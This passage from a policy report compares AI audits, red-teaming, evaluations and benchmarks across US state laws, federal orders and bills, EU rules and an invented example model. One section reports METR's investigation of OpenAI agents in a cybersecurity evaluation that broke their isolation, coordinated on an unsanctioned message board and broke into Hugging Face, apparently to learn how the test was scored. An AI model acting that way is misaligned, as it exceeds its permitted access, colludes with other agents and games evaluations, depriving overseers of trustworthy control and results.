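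*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't audit a model rigorously if they can only enter prompts and read the answers. Like a red team, an auditor with this black-box access who finds no problems hasn't shown that there are none. White-box access lets the auditor inspect a model's internal workings and train it further, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

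Developers worry that auditors will leak secrets. Casper and colleagues answered that a company can let auditors run tests through a secure connection without handing over the model, or have them work on its premises under a strict contract. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already see confidential records on similar terms.

Brundage and colleagues take up both problems in their January 2026 paper, which AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, led. They define frontier AI auditing as checking a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much a reader has to take on trust:

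- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
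- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would have auditors take still less for granted. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

The levels would be useful because two auditors can reach the same written conclusion after doing very different amounts of work. One may have read the company's summary of its tests, while the other may have rerun them. A reader who sees "AAL-1" at least knows that the auditor could have missed a determined effort to deceive them.

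To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes that they disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. It also recommends urgently looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting oversight board.

Several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI models, certify products or insure AI companies, and these organisations could gain business if audits became common. This is a reason to be careful with its optimism about growing the industry quickly, but less of a reason to doubt the assurance levels, which would make weak audits easier to spot.

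### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one example of an audit requirement. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

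The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

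A traditional rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Under that law, the employer in the example can publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool. Because the auditor has a formula but no standard for judging the result, the exercise is closer to an independent measurement than to an audit. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose candidates at random would score close to a perfect 1.0.

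For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may be violating the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool isn't covered. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

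The city agency in charge did not do much better. In a December 2025 audit of the agency's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The comptroller's review was a proper audit, with the law as its criteria, and the public learned more about Local Law 144 from it than from most of the bias audits.

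### What the Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) leaves companies less room to exempt themselves. It requires audits of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose similar duties on developers but don't require audits.

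From January 1, 2028, each of these large developers must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". "This Section" is Section 10 of the Act, which is titled "Frontier AI framework" but also contains several other duties, so the audit covers those duties too.

| What a large developer must do | Section | Within the audit? |
|---|---|---|
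| Publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it yearly | 10 | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 10 | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | 10 | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | 10 | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | 15 | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | 18 | No |
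| Protect whistleblowers | 20 | No |

The audit thus covers less than the Act and somewhat more than the framework. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure, but not whether it told the state about an incident in time.

Lawyers summarising the Act for clients described the audit in different ways. Wilson Sonsini described an audit of compliance with the framework requirements, which is close to the text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the auditor assesses compliance with the Act's requirements in general, which is too broad. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an annual audit of developers' "compliance", which is correct but incomplete.

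Other summaries describe the audit as one of a model rather than a company. The headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models", although the article correctly describes an audit of compliance with the framework section. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations". The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* goes furthest, saying that the law enables "independent inspections of AI systems".

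The audit clause doesn't require anyone to run a model, but a hospital manager who reads these descriptions could reasonably think that an outsider will have tested the model the hospital is buying.

An auditor might still do so. The developer must follow its framework, which has to cover how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A demanding auditor could rerun a test to check whether the company reported it honestly. Crowell & Moring's wording therefore fairly describes what a thorough auditor may examine, but not what the auditor must judge.

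The Act is not consistent about this either. Section 17 lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, if the state designates one. Among other things, that law would have to require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". The Act's own audit clause, in Section 10, doesn't cover incident reporting, so Section 17 describes a wider audit than Illinois requires.

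Compared with a financial audit, the Illinois version is weakest in its criteria. Section 10 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set those thresholds. A developer could choose very lenient ones, follow them and pass. Publishing the framework offers some protection, because critics can object to it. The audit also mostly covers catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine much more, including addiction to AI and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

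The access rules are fairly generous. Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may forbid them to copy documents or take notes, and require them to work on its premises. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself.

The developer chooses its auditor and pays it, as in a financial audit. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Act sets no waiting period for people who move between the two, and it doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing a safety programme it helped design.

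The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. DLA Piper notes that state officials have no explicit right to an unredacted copy. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some.

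A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that the requirement covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A bad report carries no penalty in itself. However, a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a separate violation, so an auditor who documents such a failure gives the state's attorney general initial evidence for a case. The Act does not penalise auditors for careless work, and auditors do not need a licence.

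### California registers auditors and Virginia studies them

California has done the reverse and regulated auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on September 9, 2026. Starting January 1, 2029, the first law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars anyone not registered with the state from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit".

A covered AI audit is one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that a company needs to comply with state law, so it is mostly a process audit. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025, applied the term to audits that a state statute required "of an AI system or model". The final wording also covers voluntary audits, but shifts the focus from the model to the controls around it.

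The new definition may cover the work of red-teaming firms, which attack safeguards to test them. A developer's safeguards could count as "systems" that it needs in order to follow the framework SB 53 requires it to publish. If so, testing them might be a covered AI audit, and the firm might have to register. The responsible agency can clarify this by regulation before 2029.

AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than the Illinois law. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the company, had a material role in its subject in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

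The law also requires the auditor to list anything within the scope of the audit that went unexamined, and any material gaps in evidence or access. Most AI test reports lack these disclosures. Unfortunately, the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. An auditor who commits misconduct can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general.

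The second law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) directs the same agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the law as a framework for independent assessments of potential safety risks.

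SB 813 nevertheless uses the same definition of a covered AI audit as AB 1405, which concerns compliance. An organisation could be designated under SB 813 for its skill in measuring how dangerous models are, and then sell a developer an audit of the developer's paperwork. Customers who see the designation on the report may assume that the audit measured the danger. The law states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

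The original bill would have given audits much more weight. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change is sensible because there was no established way to certify a model as safe, and victims would have had to rebut a certificate of unknown quality.

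Virginia has been more cautious and has only ordered a study, through HB 797, which the governor approved in April 2026 according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The enacted text, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), gave a legislative commission until November 1, 2026 to report on whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, and to look into licensing only if it recommended such a framework. The proposed organisations would check models and applications against best practices for preventing injury and property damage, which is closer to product testing than California's definition is.

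### Auditors before standards

The trade group BSA | The Software Alliance objects that California is building an auditing regime before the infrastructure for it exists. David London, who heads the group's state government relations, told the legal news service MLex (2026) that national and international efforts to develop AI standards are still under way, and that a separate state regime would add fragmentation.

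AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where there are none, two registered auditors can use different methods on the same company and reach opposite conclusions. The registry will carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their official registration number in their advertising, and that number may impress customers more than the notice does.

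Supporters reply that standards and auditors have to develop together. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, described the California laws to MLex as a first step toward the infrastructure for later audit requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws but would prefer national rules. A federal bill that would require audits, the FRONTIER Act, has not advanced. California's timetable also helps its case, because the agency must consult working groups and set its criteria for verification organisations a year before registration becomes compulsory. Auditors who register must disclose which standards they use and what supports their claims about their methods.

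The history of accounting offers some support both for requiring audits before standards exist and for waiting. Congress required companies selling securities to the public to provide audited accounts in 1933, but American accountants didn't adopt a general set of auditing standards until 1948. Waiting for the standards would have meant 15 years without mandatory audits. But McKesson & Robbins fooled its auditors during those years, and the embarrassment helped bring about the standards.

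The objection applies more strongly to Illinois. California's auditors can do voluntary work for years while standards develop, whereas Illinois requires audits from January 2028 "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards by that name, which cover how to plan an audit and gather evidence, but they don't explain how to judge whether a developer has assessed a bioweapons risk properly. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise and AI researchers may lack auditing experience. The first reports will probably vary widely in quality, and Illinois has not set up a body to inspect the auditors.

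### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation of what the agents had done, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was some of the most informative outside scrutiny of the year, but it was not an audit.

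METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. An outsider could not have reached these conclusions by testing OpenAI's public products.

METR investigated independently, used evidence and published its findings, but it was examining what had happened and why. It did not judge OpenAI against a standard, so the findings can't show that the company passed or failed one. Anyone who cites the report as proof that "an independent auditor reviewed OpenAI's safety practices" is claiming a verdict that METR didn't give.

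An investigator can pursue any question the evidence raises, but an auditor has to answer the ones in the criteria. Had the Illinois law been in force, an auditor would have asked whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, including its procedures for incidents and for risks from internal use. The auditor could have answered yes without discovering the message board. Because incident reporting is in Section 15, the auditor would not have had to decide whether OpenAI was required to report the break-in to the state. That question is difficult because the Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it is debatable whether a hacking test is such an evaluation.

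## How laws and official guidance merge the four

It is easy to mistake METR's investigation for an audit when official texts use the words just as loosely. Laws, orders and guidance confuse the four practices in four ways:

- They use the name of one practice, usually red-teaming, for all testing.
- They list several practices as if any of them would do.
- They ask for an "external" or "independent" examiner, which readers take to mean an auditor.
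- They treat the fact that a test took place as a good result.

Few of the texts are careless throughout. Several keep two practices apart in one clause and run them together in the next.

### "Red-teaming" as a name for all testing

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The first, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The document doesn't define red-teaming, but it lists what the companies should pay attention to, including whether a model makes weapons easier to build, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates.

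Searching for failures can't answer most of these questions. To address the whole list properly, a company would also need an uplift study for weapons, a dangerous-capability evaluation for self-copying and a measurement of discrimination across many answers, and it would have to call all of them red-teaming.

The commitments did not define red-teaming, so readers supplied their own definitions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), described it as adversarial testing meant to exploit deficiencies in a system. SSTI, a non-profit that promotes technology-based economic development, wrote that red teams test systems "without the knowledge of the team that created them". That definition would exclude most of what AI companies call red-teaming, because the developers organise those exercises. CNAS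 (2023), a Washington think tank, summarised the companies' promise as "internal and external security testing".

A legal summary on JD Supra changed the commitment the most. In its version, the companies would use "internal and/or external red-teaming to verify AI safety". The original has "and" instead of "and/or", so a company couldn't rely on its own staff alone. The original also doesn't promise that red-teaming will verify safety, and it includes the caveat that systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming".

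Three months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which did define AI red-teaming. The order calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and adds that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this work.

"Most often" means that the methods needn't be adversarial. Running a fixed set of 1,000 questions to see which ones a model gets wrong is a structured effort to find flaws, so a benchmark could qualify as red-teaming. So could nearly any other test, since the flaws that the order lists include "limitations". The order's definitions section has 33 entries but none for evaluation, benchmark or audit, so officials who wanted to require a particular kind of test had only this one broadly defined term to use.

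CSET published an explainer on the term "red-teaming" in 2023, after the DEF CON exercise. One of its two opposing complaints was that people used the term too narrowly. At DEF CON, thousands of visitors typed prompts into eight language models, trying, for instance, to make them reveal a fake credit card number. CSET compared this to stress-testing software and pointed out that it leaves out attackers who steal the model itself, tamper with its training data or extract private data through a plug-in. Google and Nvidia already included some of these attacks in their own red-teaming.

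The other complaint was that people used "red-teaming" too broadly, for "all kinds of AI testing and evaluation". CSET warned that a legal requirement that used the term this way would be "wide open for interpretation", and that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure.

The order's definition partly addresses the complaint about narrowness, because "vulnerabilities" can include ways to steal a model, but it makes the other problem worse. The broad usage also continued after the order ended. In June 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) described Biden as having made companies share "safety tests, known as 'red-teaming'".

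The order was more careful in defining the models it covered. It applied to models that could, for example, substantially help non-experts make biological weapons, "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". This definition separated what a model is able to do from what its safeguards allow, so a developer couldn't escape the order by showing that its chatbot refused dangerous requests.

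### Lists that treat different tests as interchangeable

Biden's order also directed NIST to create "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", a phrase that uses three of the four terms. Testers can evaluate a capability, but an auditor needs criteria, and the phrase doesn't include any. "Benchmarks" is also ambiguous here, since it could mean sets of test questions or standards for companies to meet.

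NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024 as one of the documents the order called for. It suggests hundreds of actions to organisations that build or use generative AI. One is to carry out evaluations, red-teaming, impact assessments or other exercises that collect structured feedback from people. Because "or" joins the items, an organisation that reads only this line could pick the cheapest one and think it had followed the advice.

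The document's appendix is much better because it treats red-teaming, field testing and consultation with affected people as separate methods. It notes that red-teaming results depend on who the testers are. It also warns that attempts to jailbreak a system may not systematically show whether the system is reliable, and that a model which passes an exam written for humans may still be unreliable in the profession concerned. NIST's newer guidance on benchmarks likewise treats them as one type of evaluation among several.

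The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, has a similar problem. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to perform "model evaluation" using standardised protocols and tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The Act doesn't define model evaluation. If the term has its broad sense, it can logically include adversarial testing, but standardised protocols suit a benchmark much better than an open-ended search.

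Article 51, by contrast, lets regulators use "indicators and benchmarks", among other tools, to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. A high score can therefore bring a developer more duties, which gives the developer a reason to put less effort into eliciting the model's full capabilities. The Act guards against this by presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is capable enough, whatever its scores.

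The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, separates the methods far better than the Act does. Its chapter on safety and security lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as different ways to evaluate a model. It separately requires developers to elicit a model's abilities and to reduce the risk that the model hides them. It also requires developers to test whether their safeguards work, which stops them from presenting a model's refusal as a lack of capability.

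The code also distinguishes independent evaluations of a model from independent reviews of the developer's security, so a company can't submit a security review as evidence of what its model can do. The methods it lists are examples, so developers still choose which ones to use, but the code requires rigorous tests and asks developers to report how they carried them out.

### When readers hear "auditor"

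*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, noted that the commitments "don't detail who will audit the technology". That was a fair criticism of their vagueness, but the companies had promised external red-teaming, and rewards or contests for outsiders who report flaws, rather than an audit. Someone who collects a reward for reporting one flaw has not examined the company and doesn't have to give an opinion on it.

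California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use "third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a model, they must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, takes the same approach. Neither law defines how independent a third party must be, so a transparency report could group an academic who refuses the company's money with a consultant who depends on it.

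A bill in the New York State Senate would add to the RAISE Act an annual check by a "third party verifier". The verifier would assess whether a developer had complied with its own framework, which is an auditor's job. The bill's definition of a third party excludes only the developer's affiliates, so a consultancy that earned most of its income from the developer could still qualify.

A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how much the wording can vary within one proposal. Its full name ends in "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act". Jay Obernolte's office promises "independent audits" in its press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The release quotes Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the bill, on "independent evaluation", and his co-sponsors on "independent oversight" and "independent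 assessments". Someone who read only the release could easily conclude that all four terms meant the same thing.

The bill gives outsiders three jobs. "Large" developers have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

| Outsider | Which developers | Question | How often |
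|---|---|---|---|
| Third party used under the developer's framework | Large and very large | Will the model exceed the risk thresholds, and do the safeguards work? | As the framework provides |
| Compliance auditor | Large and very large | Did the developer follow its framework? | Every year |
| Licensed "independent verification organization" | Very large only | Are the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards adequate? | At least every six months |

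This division is unusually clear. The auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, and the verification organisation judges whether those promises were good enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and still receive a very poor assessment. The audit is slightly narrower than the one in Illinois, where the auditor must also check duties outside the framework.

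The sponsors improved the division of roles during drafting. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June draft had the verification organisations perform both "audits and assessments". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, describes the two roles correctly in a commentary. It also praises Congress for leaving technical standards out of the bill, so that assessors can change their methods as models change.

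Some clauses still blur the roles. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and does not include verifying models in that definition. But the government can revoke the licence of an assessor (a verification organisation, or IVO) if "models verified by the IVO" turn out to be insufficiently safe. Assessors who could lose their licences over a model's behaviour would probably want to test it, and the bill does ask them to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods when they apply. The definition would be better if it included such testing.

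The reporting rules also confuse auditing with assessing. After each assessment, the developer must send the government the assessor's "determination regarding the developer's conformance" with its framework. But the bill assigns the question of conformance to the compliance auditor and doesn't list it among the required contents of an assessment report. The government could therefore receive conflicting conclusions from two independent reviewers.

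The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office calls the bill's standard for acceptable risk "the benchmark for IVO assessment". Here "benchmark" means the criterion for a judgment, not a set of test questions. A few pages into the bill, "benchmarks" are tools that assessors use for measurement.

The standard is easy to misread. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A quite dangerous model could therefore pass if its expected benefits were large enough. A hospital that saw "independently verified: acceptable catastrophic risk" in a brochure would probably assume the risk was low.

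### When taking a test counts as passing it

The policy section of Executive Order 14110 says that "testing and evaluations" will "help ensure that AI systems function as intended", resist misuse and comply with federal law. Tests can reveal failures in these areas, but they help ensure good behaviour only if someone acts on a bad result, and the order didn't require developers to withhold a model that tested badly.

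The reporting rule in the same order had a subtler flaw. It required companies to report a model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing", and any changes made "to improve performance on these red-team tests". The word "performance" suits a benchmark, but a better red-team result may only reflect weaker testers, or fixes for the exact attacks they used. The rule was still worth having, because officials would have learned which failures a company had found and what it had done about them.

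The 2023 commitments use similar wording, with companies promising to publish the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Judging a model fit requires a limit on acceptable failure, and the commitments don't set one.

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, avoids most of these problems by requiring less. It directs agencies to set up "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

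Crossing this threshold means that a model is very capable and may be dangerous, not that it has been approved. The order doesn't provide for any judgment on whether a model is safe, and it expressly rules out being read as a licensing requirement. It doesn't use the words "red-teaming", "evaluation" or "audit".

Law firms and reporters describing the order supplied the missing terms, or similar ones. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* describes the benchmarking as part of an "evaluation framework", some of it hidden from the public. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government would get models before their wider release, "pending the federal review". Crowell & Moring also describe a "voluntary review", but add that the order imposes no safety testing.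 A developer could truthfully advertise that the government had access to its model for 30 days, and many customers would assume that the government had approved it.

Officials may well test the models they receive. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But the agreements provide for those evaluations, and the order requires only the benchmark.

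"Benchmark" is a slightly odd name for a process that compares a dangerous ability with a threshold, since that is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot check how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability.

Some official testers have been much clearer about the limits of their work than the texts that call for it. When the British government set up what is now UK AISI in 2023, it said the institute's evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, calling their findings preliminary and saying they had worked with limited time and resources. UK AISI also described its Zero Energy results as a lower bound. Testers lose nothing by stating these limits, and doing so makes it harder for a developer to use a government test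 as an endorsement.

### What a developer could do and still comply

The table lists the minimum that each text seems to require. Most leading developers do more, but when a developer says "we complied", readers can safely infer only that it met this minimum.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary, and meant to last until regulation replaces them | Have staff and some outside experts red-team each major new model, then publish the results, good or bad. |
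| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Report red-team results and any fixes. Until NIST issued guidance, a company that had run no red-team tests on biological weapons had no such results to report. |
| NIST AI 600-1, 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Nothing is compulsory. |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Binding, with duties since August 2025 | Evaluate and attack the model in-house, and reduce the systemic risks. Article 55 doesn't require an outside tester. |
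| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act | Use outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that describes modest use of third parties, and disclose that none tested a given model. |
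| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California. |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, but participation is voluntary | Decline to take part. |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill, not law | Pass an audit against a lenient framework. A very large developer must also get an assessment, publish it and respond to its recommendations. |

The European entries look weaker in the table than they are. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as test for them, so a company that found a serious danger and ignored it would break the law even if its tests were excellent. The Act as adopted also gave the European Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026. California and New York likewise require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an ambitious framework binds a company more tightly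 than a vague one, and a cautious company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague one.

The FRONTIER Act divides roles clearly but leaves a gap in enforcement. If an assessor finds a very large developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe the corrective action it "has taken or intends to take". The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that action is enough, and the developer passes the opinion on to the government. This part of the bill lists penalties for failing to hire an assessor, obstructing one, missing a report or misleading the government, but not for receiving an unfavorable assessment.

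The Commerce Department could also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But a developer that received a poor assessment, and whose model posed no imminent catastrophic risk, could comply with the text of the bill for some time while truthfully telling customers that it had undergone independent verification.

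A licensed organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from its wilful misconduct. This immunity might persuade more firms to assess models, but it would remove one of the pressures that make financial auditors careful. The government's power to revoke licences would have to replace that pressure.

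The bill's prospects are uncertain. It was introduced on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September, with new language on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could not impose their own new duties on auditing and verification for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws that impose such duties.

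Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a scheme for scoring AI rules in seven countries, with the European Union as a comparator. The scheme scores red-teaming and auditing separately, although it groups them under one criterion called "Red Teaming and Auditing". Readers can therefore see from the scores when a country requires red-teaming but has no audits.

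The researchers must also tie each score to a specific provision, and they record separately whether that provision is binding. This would prevent a detailed but voluntary document such as AI 600-1 from being counted as law. The scheme's main limit, which they acknowledge, is that it assesses what a government has written, not enforcement or results. A country could therefore score highly for auditing before any auditor there had signed a report.

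## A worked example: one model, four reports, and the wrong conclusions drawn from them

Suppose a developer does more than any of these laws and orders require. It red-teams its model, runs a benchmark and a dangerous-capability evaluation, and hires an auditor. All of this is done honestly, and the developer publishes the results. Readers can still believe things about the model that nobody tested.

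Heron is an invented model, and every number about it is invented too. It is a chatbot that can also write and run code, and the worry is that criminals will use it to break into computer networks. Its developer publishes four reports:

- Twenty outside red-teamers attack the finished product for 20 hours each, or 400 hours in total. They find 12 ways to get help with hacking that Heron should refuse. The developer repairs all 12, and none of them works when the testers try again.
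- In a refusal benchmark, Heron gets 1,000 plainly worded requests for help with hacking and refuses every one.
- In a capability evaluation, testers switch off the safeguards and set Heron 400 hacking tasks. The developer's threshold is 50%. Heron solves 38% at first, then 56% after a second team gives it better tools and a bigger computing budget.
- An outside auditor examines the company's records and concludes that it substantially complied with its own frontier AI framework, which requires extra safeguards for any model over the threshold.

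The developer could truthfully advertise that Heron was red-teamed, had a perfect score on a safety benchmark, was evaluated for dangerous capabilities and was independently audited. The table shows what each result establishes.

| Report | Strongest sentence it supports | Nearest sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Heron had at least 12 failures, and those 12 attacks no longer work. | Heron has few failures left. |
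| Refusal benchmark | Heron probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of requests like these. | Heron holds up against people who try to get round its refusals. |
| Capability evaluation, first round | Heron solved 38% of the tasks with the first team's tools and budget. | Heron can't reach 50%. |
| Capability evaluation, second round | Heron has reached the threshold. | Heron can do no better than 56%. |
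| Audit | The developer substantially followed its own framework. | The framework is good enough. |

### Repaired findings read as a low failure rate

The red team found twelve failures and all twelve were fixed, but this doesn't show that none remain. Nor can the red-team report be used to calculate how often the model fails in ordinary conversations, because it counts neither those conversations nor the failures in them. The only rate it contains is one new failure for every 33 hours of work, which depends on the testers as much as on the model.

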